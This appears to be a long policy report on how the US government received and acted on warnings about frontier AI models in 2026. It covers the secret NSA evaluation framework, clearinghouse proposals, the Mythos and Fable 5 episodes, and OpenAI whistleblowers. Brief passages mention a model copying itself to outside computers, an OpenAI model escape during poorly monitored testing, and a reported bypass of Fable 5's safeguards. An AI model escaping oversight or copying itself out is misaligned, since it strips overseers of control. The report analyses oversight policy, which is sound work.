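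White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Three people familiar with the talks told Axios that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework. The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. The official answered that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone.

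Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because of the secrecy, a smaller developer that wasn't invited can't find out what the government would do with its model. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was also unclear whether allied governments could qualify as trusted partners.

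By September, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued federal agencies to obtain the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, argued that secret criteria invite corruption as well as mistakes that outsiders could have caught. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

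In one decision that became public, the White House told developers on 4 August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. Officials may have feared that reviews would slow American developers while Chinese developers kept releasing capable, cheaper models.

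Testing before release matters most for models with downloadable weights. If officials find a danger in a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A voluntary month of testing seems a small burden compared with that risk, and excluding these models from testing is harder to defend than the secrecy.

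### What is known of its use

Some companies gave the government early access before the framework existed. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to officials before release.

The start date of the new programme is less clear. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether any company had provided an unreleased model. The NSA may have wanted some of this access for purposes other than safety testing, since it also uses commercial models in its own work.

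Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest case. The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that when Google announced the model on 30 September, it said it was taking part in the voluntary process and was giving the model to selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for public release. If Google followed the sequence in the order, officials had Argon before those partners did. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google has confirmed it gave the government early access. Neither article gives the date of that access or the NSA's conclusions, so the public can't tell whether the review changed anything.

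OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying customers over the following days. The company's launch post describes internal tests and assessments by outside experts, but does not say whether Astra went through the federal framework.

The first customers got Astra on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to start by 4 August, the day companies were going over the framework at the White House. OpenAI finished the tests behind its warning about Astra's hacking abilities on 6 August, so a review prompted by those results could have lasted at most 28 days.

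### Whether a voluntary review works as a licence

The White House denies that the review is a licence, and the order's text supports this, since nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Cairncross has argued against regulation in general, saying it would "strangle" development and be obsolete within 48 hours. He wants a flexible arrangement in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

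The president may also lack the power to go further. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, who sees no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing companies to submit their models. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers say the president can still demand information from industry, as Biden did under the Defense Production Act. These views are compatible, because requiring a company to share test results is a much smaller demand than requiring it to submit the model.

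The Next Web argues that the review is still a gate in practice, since companies face secret benchmarks, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview that they can't publicly evaluate or challenge. On its own this argument is weak, because a company that objects to the review can release its model without it.

Export controls make the pressure on companies to volunteer their models much stronger. The order does not change those controls, and Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. In June, the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. Companies will take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer their next model, despite what section 3 promises.

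The review isn't a licence in law. Whether it is one in practice depends on what would happen to a developer that refused to take part, and no leading developer has publicly refused. If companies do feel obliged to wait for approval, they are worse off than ordinary licence applicants, who can usually read the standard and appeal against the decision. They would also have a reason to delay giving the NSA access to their most capable models for as long as possible, most simply by using them only internally.

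### The months before release

Neither channel rules out early testing. CAISI has examined unreleased models, and the order invites developers to ask about models still under development, but in both cases the developer decides when to approach the government.

A company might finish training a model in January, start using it for AI research in February and plan to give it to partners at the start of July. If the company offers the full 30 days, officials get the model at the start of June, after the company has already used it for four months to help build its successor. The 30-day period never begins if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

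Earlier access would still not show officials how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that AI research has not significantly accelerated end to end, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. A government tester with a copy of Argon could not check these findings without knowing how Google's staff use it and how the company's pace of research has changed. METR had to go inside Anthropic to get that kind of evidence.

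Inspection inside the company would fill much of this gap, at a higher cost in staff and in exposed trade secrets.

| What officials want to know | Developer's report | Government test before release | Inspectors inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model can hack or help make weapons | The company's results, from tests it chose | Officials' own results, best without safeguards | The company's raw results, and new tests if inspectors can run them |
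| How much AI speeds up research | The company's estimate | Very little | Work records and interviews with staff |
| What unreleased models can do | Depends on the reporting rule | Nothing, unless the company offers the model | Most of what the company knows |
| When they find out | Days to months after the company does | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | While the work is going on |

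Officials could also get more from testing if a different event triggered it. Under the present order, the access period counts back from a planned release. If it started instead when a developer gave notice that an internal model might have crossed a threshold, officials could follow up the developer's report with their own tests while the model was still internal. This would require prompt notice from developers and an office ready to act on it.

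## Who receives a warning and what is kept confidential

No federal law makes one American office responsible for receiving reports about dangerous AI abilities and passing them to the agencies that could respond, so a developer that wants to warn the government must first work out whom to call. The most detailed plan for such an office dates from June 2024, and *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) summarises it for Congress. The plan sets out a process called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which covers abilities that could do serious harm but might also help defenders. Its designers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups. The process centres on a clearinghouse, an office that receives reports, judges their urgency and alerts the agencies able to act.

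### How a report would travel

Anyone who discovers a dangerous ability could report it, including the developer's own testers, outside evaluators under contract, government testers, independent researchers and whistleblowing employees. The law would require only developers of advanced models to report. An independent researcher would normally tell the developer too, but could go straight to the clearinghouse if the developer did nothing.

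A standard form would identify the model and give the results of all tests for dangerous abilities, the computing power used in training, and the developer's plans for reducing the risk. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief or competitor would want and which most defenders don't need. These omissions make sense in a report about weapons, but less so in one about AI research automation, where officials need to know something about how the company works.

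The clearinghouse would judge urgency by adapting a method that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. CISA considers how much damage a flaw could do and how easily attackers could automate its use, then assigns it one of four responses, ranging from tracking it to acting immediately. The designers prefer this to the better-known severity scores from 1 to 10 because a score doesn't always help people decide what to do. An AI version would need agreed definitions, since one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

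The clearinghouse would then alert a working group for that kind of danger, set up in advance so that its agencies would already know whom to work with. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, the Department of Homeland Security on chemical weapons, CISA on hacking and mass deception, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons. Each group could bring in companies and outside experts. If hundreds of people or more might die, the matter would go to the president and the National Security Council.

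No existing agency is an obvious lead for models that act autonomously, so the clearinghouse would have to handle those itself. It would probably have to handle AI research automation too, which is a weakness because that danger may leave the least time to respond and the clearinghouse would have no established agency to refer it to.

Kraprayoon and colleagues budget $8 million a year for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They assume that five to ten companies run tests about once a quarter. If each company sent a report every quarter in each of the six areas, they would send 120 to 240 a year, and any more would have to come from outsiders. If the companies reported monthly, they would send 360 to 720 a year, or up to about one a week per staff member. An office of 15 could probably sort that many reports but not investigate them.

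### A report about a pathogen

The designers imagine a company preparing to release a new version of an AI tool for biological design. Before the release, university researchers adapt the tool and find that it can design viruses that would probably work. Some of the designs do not resemble known pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order screen mainly for that resemblance, so they might unknowingly sell someone the parts for these viruses.

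1. The researchers tell the developer, which has to notify the clearinghouse. If it does not, the researchers can do so themselves.
2. The clearinghouse recognises a biological danger and alerts the working group.
3. The group confirms the finding in a military biology laboratory, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies assess what an attacker could make.
4. Officials ask the developer to restrict the tool to people at recognised institutions who have a good reason to use it.
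5. Agencies and DNA companies develop screening that looks for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences, and government scientists explore using the tool to design vaccines.

In this scenario, many other groups could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, according to forecasts, and one of them might let anyone download it. So the defenders have less than a year to put better screening in place.

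In the example, the Defense Department and the health department share the lead, but the plan's own list gives biology to the health department. Officials would need to settle beforehand who leads. Confirming the finding could also be dangerous if it meant making one of the viruses. A private researcher might even commit a crime by checking whether an ability is real, for instance by making an illegal substance to prove that a design works.

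More people learn about the tool at every step. At first only a few researchers and company staff know, but better screening would require the help of many DNA companies. If n people know a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak in m months is 1 − (1 − p)^(nm). With p at 0.1%, the chance of a leak over six months is 26% when 50 people know and 95% when 500 do. The real probabilities are unknown, but planners who need the help of hundreds of people should assume that the secret will get out. DNA companies could start work on better screening without learning which tool prompted the request.

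### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

The designers borrowed the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling flaws in software. Before this practice developed, according to an essay by staff at the cable company Comcast, published by Aspen Digital, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, software makers occasionally denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. From the late 1980s, response centres such as the one at Carnegie Mellon University helped establish a more orderly process. A researcher now usually reports a flaw privately, and the details are published after the maker has had time to fix it.

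There may be nothing to fix when an AI model has a dangerous ability. A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't prepare hospitals or DNA companies for what the next model will do. Other organisations have to make those preparations, and many of them have never dealt with an AI company.

Competitors also limit how long secrecy can last. A software maker can fix a flaw in its own program for everyone who installs the patch. But a developer that finds its model can design a pathogen has no control over other developers' models, and a competitor using similar methods may be only months behind. That competitor may not test for the ability, or may release its model for anyone to download. Keeping the first model secret delays attackers only while they do not know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it.

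There is also no natural date for publication. Publishing a software flaw once a patch exists encourages people to install the patch, but it might never be safe to publish an account of how to make a model design viruses.

The comparison works best for hacking, because the individual flaws a model finds can be patched. In the designers' other example, a developer warns the government about a model that is very good at attacking critical infrastructure. Agencies then use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country has a model of similar strength, but its attacks achieve very little.

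### Two later designs

Executive Order 14409, which set up the NSA's review of new models, also applies the clearinghouse idea to hacking. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws to avoid duplicated work, confirm that the flaws are real, and get patches out in a sensible order.

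This could be very useful when an AI model suddenly finds thousands of flaws. But it deals with the flaws a model finds, and the order doesn't direct it to receive reports about what models can do. A developer whose model could design a pathogen or automate AI research would have no reason to contact it.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI threat fusion centre where companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information with each other. The centre would start with biology, since the government has few established ways of sharing information about biological threats with AI companies. A company might report that its model had gained a dangerous ability or that someone suspicious was asking it about pathogens. In return, the government could describe how real weapons programmes work, which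 would help the company decide what to test for.

| | Coordinated disclosure | Fusion centre | Treasury clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it handles | Dangerous abilities of any kind | Classified threats, starting with biology | Software flaws |
| Who supplies information | Developers, testers, researchers and whistleblowers | AI companies and government agencies | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies |
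| What companies get back | Help with defences | Intelligence about threats | Coordinated patches |
| Status | Proposed in 2024 | Proposed in July 2026 | Ordered in June 2026 |

Two-way sharing would give companies a reason to take part, which the 2024 plan mostly lacks, but it would also make the centre harder to run. Hersman acknowledges that few company employees will get security clearances, and that only US citizens can. The centre would rely on a small group of cleared experts, occasional one-time access for others, and "tear lines", which mark where a less secret version of a document begins. Many of the engineers who could use the intelligence would see only the less secret version.

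Hersman also wants firewalls to stop officials from using the information a company shares to punish it. Companies have reason to worry, since the government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. But a firewall that kept officials from restricting a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of a warning. H.R. 9477's approach is better because it limits enforcement based on a report but still lets officials respond to the danger.

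Export controls are another obstacle. A company that shares details of how its model helps with weapons may break the law, so its lawyers may consider silence safer. Hersman suggests legal safe harbours, which would protect companies that share information in good faith. Congress could create these without building a new centre, and they would make every other reporting channel more useful.

### What an emergency channel needs

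A routine reporting system could have handled OpenAI's late-night finding about Astra the next morning. But if a model were copying itself to outside computers, the company would need to reach someone immediately, even at night, and that person would need to know whom to call at that hour.

Some of what this requires already exists. CAISI works with several leading developers under its testing agreements, and its work in classified settings requires cleared staff. But the government has not said whom a developer should call outside business hours, and IFP still recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The 2024 plan calls for companies to meet regularly with the relevant agencies and rehearse crises with them, and Hersman proposes similar exercises. Rehearsals would be cheap and would test whether developers could reach the right officials.

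Secure communications are less developed. Hersman argues that existing organisations lack the classified systems and legal authority for this kind of sharing. A company can telephone an official, but it might not be able to explain on an unsecured line what its model has done.

The largest gap is the lack of a duty officer who understands AI. The 2024 plan identified government hotlines for other kinds of incident, but none had AI experts on staff by default. The June order doesn't create such a post. A developer could satisfy the state laws' 24-hour rule on imminent danger by calling the police, but a police dispatcher is unlikely to know what to do about a model that is copying itself.

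Staffing one desk around the clock, or 168 hours a week, would take at least five people, a third of the 2024 plan's staff. An expert with a secure phone who is on call outside office hours would cost much less and would probably be enough for now. The National Response Center, which takes reports of oil and chemical spills at any hour, could forward AI calls to that expert.

### Congress, allies and rival developers

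After the first notification, someone has to decide who else to tell. Some agencies were left out when Anthropic first shared its Mythos model. Leaving agencies out can do harm, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely. The decision should depend on whether a recipient could do something useful with the information, and how much detail they would need.

Congress can change the law, provide money and question the officials handling a warning, but it rarely needs to know how to reproduce a dangerous ability. The House bill H.R. 9477 would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. That seems about right for the most sensitive cases, as long as the rest of Congress later learns how many warnings arrived and what officials did about them.

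Allied governments may need more detail, since a pathogen or computer worm would not stop at the American border. The 2024 plan suggests telling close intelligence partners or groups of countries that already cooperate against weapons proliferation. Hersman thinks a joint international centre would take too long to negotiate. She would build on existing links, such as the one between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and later add Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Export controls could still hinder sharing, even between close allies.

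On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China and Russia, so its members are unlikely to send each other early details of a model that can design weapons. They might agree on what counts as a serious incident and on when to warn each other about a model that has escaped. Such an agreement would help governments that have no frontier developers and now depend on what companies and larger countries choose to tell them.

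Deciding what to tell rival developers is hardest. If one company's model crosses a threshold, similar models may have crossed it too, and their developers may not know. The clearinghouse could ask every developer to run the same test without saying which company prompted the request. But the choice of test would give competitors a hint about the capability, and they might try to build it. Companies also fear that sharing results with each other could break competition law. Hersman proposes combining anonymised data inside the centre so that companies don't exchange it directly.

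### Secrecy and publicity

One argument for secrecy is that publicly revealing that an unreleased model can hack into power stations would tell spies which weights to steal. A public announcement might also encourage racing, because a company that learns a rival has automated much of its research may cut corners to catch up.

Officials may also fear panic. There is some evidence about this from September 2026, when Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic and published a resignation letter. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that he was worried about AI escaping human control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the letter was viewed more than 100 million times within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes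 a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency".

The alarm was real, but it is not clear that it did harm. According to The News International, it got three senators with very different views on AI to support the same legislation. It also made some people suspicious. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’* that in October, Senator Bernie Moreno called comments by Anthropic's Dario Amodei "panic-inducing" and accused him of alarmism ahead of the company's share offering. Both reactions followed general warnings that insiders made in public. Regular official figures might have given Congress firmer evidence to debate and made warnings harder to dismiss as marketing.

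Openness also lets people check what the government does. An agency that learns of a new hacking ability might want to use it instead of helping others defend against it. Because the NSA has good reasons to want such tools, the public should want someone else to know about them. Secret rules raise the same concern. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Smaller developers told Nolan they fear secret arrangements will favour the large companies that help write them.

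The Comcast essay argues that people came to trust software disclosure because they could see how the process worked, even while individual flaws stayed secret. In the same way, a government could publish who receives AI warnings, how quickly they respond and how they choose whom to tell, without revealing any dangerous ability. The argument is good, though Comcast has an interest in it because the company runs infrastructure and would like early access to powerful models.

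What companies themselves should disclose is a separate matter. IFP lists five categories of information that would help outsiders understand automated AI research:

1. general measurements of AI abilities and the science behind them, such as how much models improve with more training;
2. measurements of the abilities used in AI research, such as coding and choosing experiments;
3. figures on each company's own automation, such as how often people review AI work and how far internal models exceed public ones;
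4. how the company manages the risks of automated research, and any incidents;
5. the documents that describe how the company wants its models to behave.

IFP generally favours public disclosure. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general science, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. It also thinks the public interest in knowing how far companies have automated their research outweighs the commercial sensitivity of the figures. It would still keep that disclosure voluntary, but would legally require companies to publish the documents on model behaviour.

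The risk of racing is a weaker reason for secrecy than it first appears. Knowing what share of a company's research tasks are done by AI, for example, would give a competitor very little help in matching it. Companies could publish such figures regularly while officials kept the methods and the details of weapons-related tests confidential. A general announcement could still be dangerous if the model was already on sale, because attackers would learn which product to try. In that case, officials should wait until the developer has restricted the model.

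Publishing a safety disclosure doesn't establish that it is true. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball compares AI companies' safety disclosures to the accounts Walmart would publish if the law required them but auditors didn't exist. Investors would have the numbers but little reason to believe them. Within 24 hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, an advocacy group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's new law. No one was responsible for settling the dispute, so people argued about it online.

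Ball proposes that private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, check whether developers keep their promises. These organisations would report both publicly and privately, and could also write confidential reports for the government on what automated AI research means for national security. This arrangement would ease the conflict between secrecy and openness, because a verifier could read a company's secret records and publish only its conclusions. Ball doesn't want the government to set detailed safety standards yet, because he doubts that officials could write good ones.

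He acknowledges that verifiers might become too friendly with the companies or cost too much for new competitors, and that their checks might become a box-ticking exercise. He advises organisations in this field and has a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. Private verifiers would probably be easier to staff than a government office, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice when the verifiers were wrong.

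### Employees as a separate channel

Employees may know about a danger that their company has not yet reported or has decided not to report. The 2024 plan calls for a whistleblower reporting unit staffed by people who understand AI, and for legal protection against retaliation. It found no such protection specific to AI companies at the time, and many employees had signed confidentiality agreements.

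California's SB 53 now offers whistleblowers some protection. According to IFP, it could protect an employee who reasonably believes that automated AI research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public.

If OpenAI employees had been able to warn a government office as well as their executives, officials could have asked about the company's monitoring of its models months before the July escape. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that draws on reporting by The New York Times. According to the letter, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives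 replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. When lawmakers asked about the escape, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its reply of 31 August.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say exactly what the three had done.

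Constantin reports that the researchers deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

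OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A company has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff tell outsiders, and disappearing messages make that hard to check. But people also use them for ordinary privacy, and the setting alone doesn't show what anyone shared. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, because the messages are gone and OpenAI has given no details.

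The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Even with such a promise, people could still disagree about what counts as safety information.

Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who simply answers an outside evaluator's questions, because that employee may not believe the company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger. Developers that invite evaluators in could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may tell them and through which channels. Ball's verifiers would need the same agreement, because they would depend on employees who felt free to answer.

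The dismissals may discourage people from speaking even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. Employees elsewhere have seen three people lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with outsiders, without learning what contact was allowed. Some of them will probably tell evaluators less, so a government that relies on those evaluators will learn less.

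## How Washington responded to new models in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic told officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, before it let anyone outside the company use it. Over the next three months, the Trump administration warned banks about the model, issued an executive order, forced two later Anthropic models off the market and delayed a release by OpenAI. Most of the dates come from the companies and government departments. The motives are harder to establish, because reporters got them largely from unnamed officials and people close to the companies.

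### The warnings about Mythos

On 29 March, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced a limited release called Project Glasswing, with 11 partners that included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. About 40 other organisations got access. The aim was to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

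Officials therefore had at least nine days' notice, and perhaps much more, since Axios did not say when the private warnings began. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* carries a statement from Anthropic that it had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence. According to the company, these officials included staff of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). None of these articles dates the briefings, so CISA may have been told in March or just before the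 release.

About a week before Anthropic released Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two cybersecurity companies. Vance and Bessent asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance, who had championed deregulation, grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos.

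On the day of the release, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of five large banks at the Treasury and warned them about the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Officials could arrange the meeting quickly partly because most of the executives were already in Washington. According to heise online, the government asked banks to use Mythos to search for flaws, and at least four of the five banks had access to it.

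Other institutions had to wait longer or rely on the news. Canadian officials met their country's banks three days later. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53, issued a bulletin on 28 April, 21 days after the release. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) takes part of its description from a security company's summary of Anthropic's statements, so the state may not have been briefed directly. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* proposes formal procedures for private meetings like the one at the Treasury. That seems sensible, since thousands of smaller American banks were not at the Treasury meeting.

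The limited release gave defenders some time, but fixing the flaws was slow. In mid-April, Cyber Daily reported that 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found still had no patch. Unauthorised users had also gained access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TheWrap.

It was already unclear who controlled the release. Anthropic presented the limits as its own decision, but Hassett said the company had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out" (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

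### Agencies with and without the model

A briefing did not guarantee that an agency could use the model. In late April, CISA still had no access, according to two unnamed sources cited by Axios, although more than 40 companies and organisations did. CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it. The Treasury was still negotiating for access, weeks after its secretary had warned the banks.

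CISA's exclusion mattered because operators of power plants, banks and other infrastructure often look to it for threat information and help setting priorities. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its budget. Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in the second week of June, about nine weeks after the limited release. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* cites an unnamed official, who added that the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear parameters for using it. By then, Anthropic was launching a successor for the general public. CISA had almost no time to look for flaws before that launch, compared with about two months for the first Glasswing partners.

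The NSA may have learned things from running Mythos that it could not have learned from a briefing. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has confirmed this. If it is true, other agencies that defend government networks had good reason to want the same test as soon as possible.

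A separate dispute made cooperation harder. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. During the litigation, it could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other departments, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The NSA was still using Mythos, even though it is part of the Defense Department.

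The dispute also affected how officials interpreted the warning. One unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" to find friends in government. Another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. On 17 April, ten days after the release, Amodei met officials at the White House, which called the talks "productive and constructive" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)).

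### The executive order and the partner list

Trump put off signing the executive order in May after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He signed the revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, 56 days after the limited release of Mythos.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected for the opposite reason, saying the order was voluntary in name only. Events ten days later gave his criticism some support.

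Trust between Anthropic and security officials had meanwhile deteriorated over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

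The White House first threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before it imposed them, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off a global telecoms company soon after the government asked, without any such threat. Other news reports named the telecoms company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched its next model.

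### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released that model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably be found.

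A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times about the launch date and that officials had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reports a stronger claim, also from one unnamed source, that Anthropic had completed testing with the government and received approval. Anthropic later made the same claim, but the officials Axios quoted did not confirm it.

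Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and that the officials suggested he tell Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

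The next day, Friday 12 June, went as follows in Washington time:

- At 1 p.m., officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a national security threat but no details. This comes from an unnamed source at the company.
- At 5:21 p.m., by Anthropic's own account, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls.
- By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

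Officials described the day differently. One told Axios that the administration had already spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Sacks wrote publicly that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly (Business Recorder). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the finding was minor, so they disagree mainly about how much warning the company had and whether it offered to do anything.

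Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

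Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

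### How strong the evidence was

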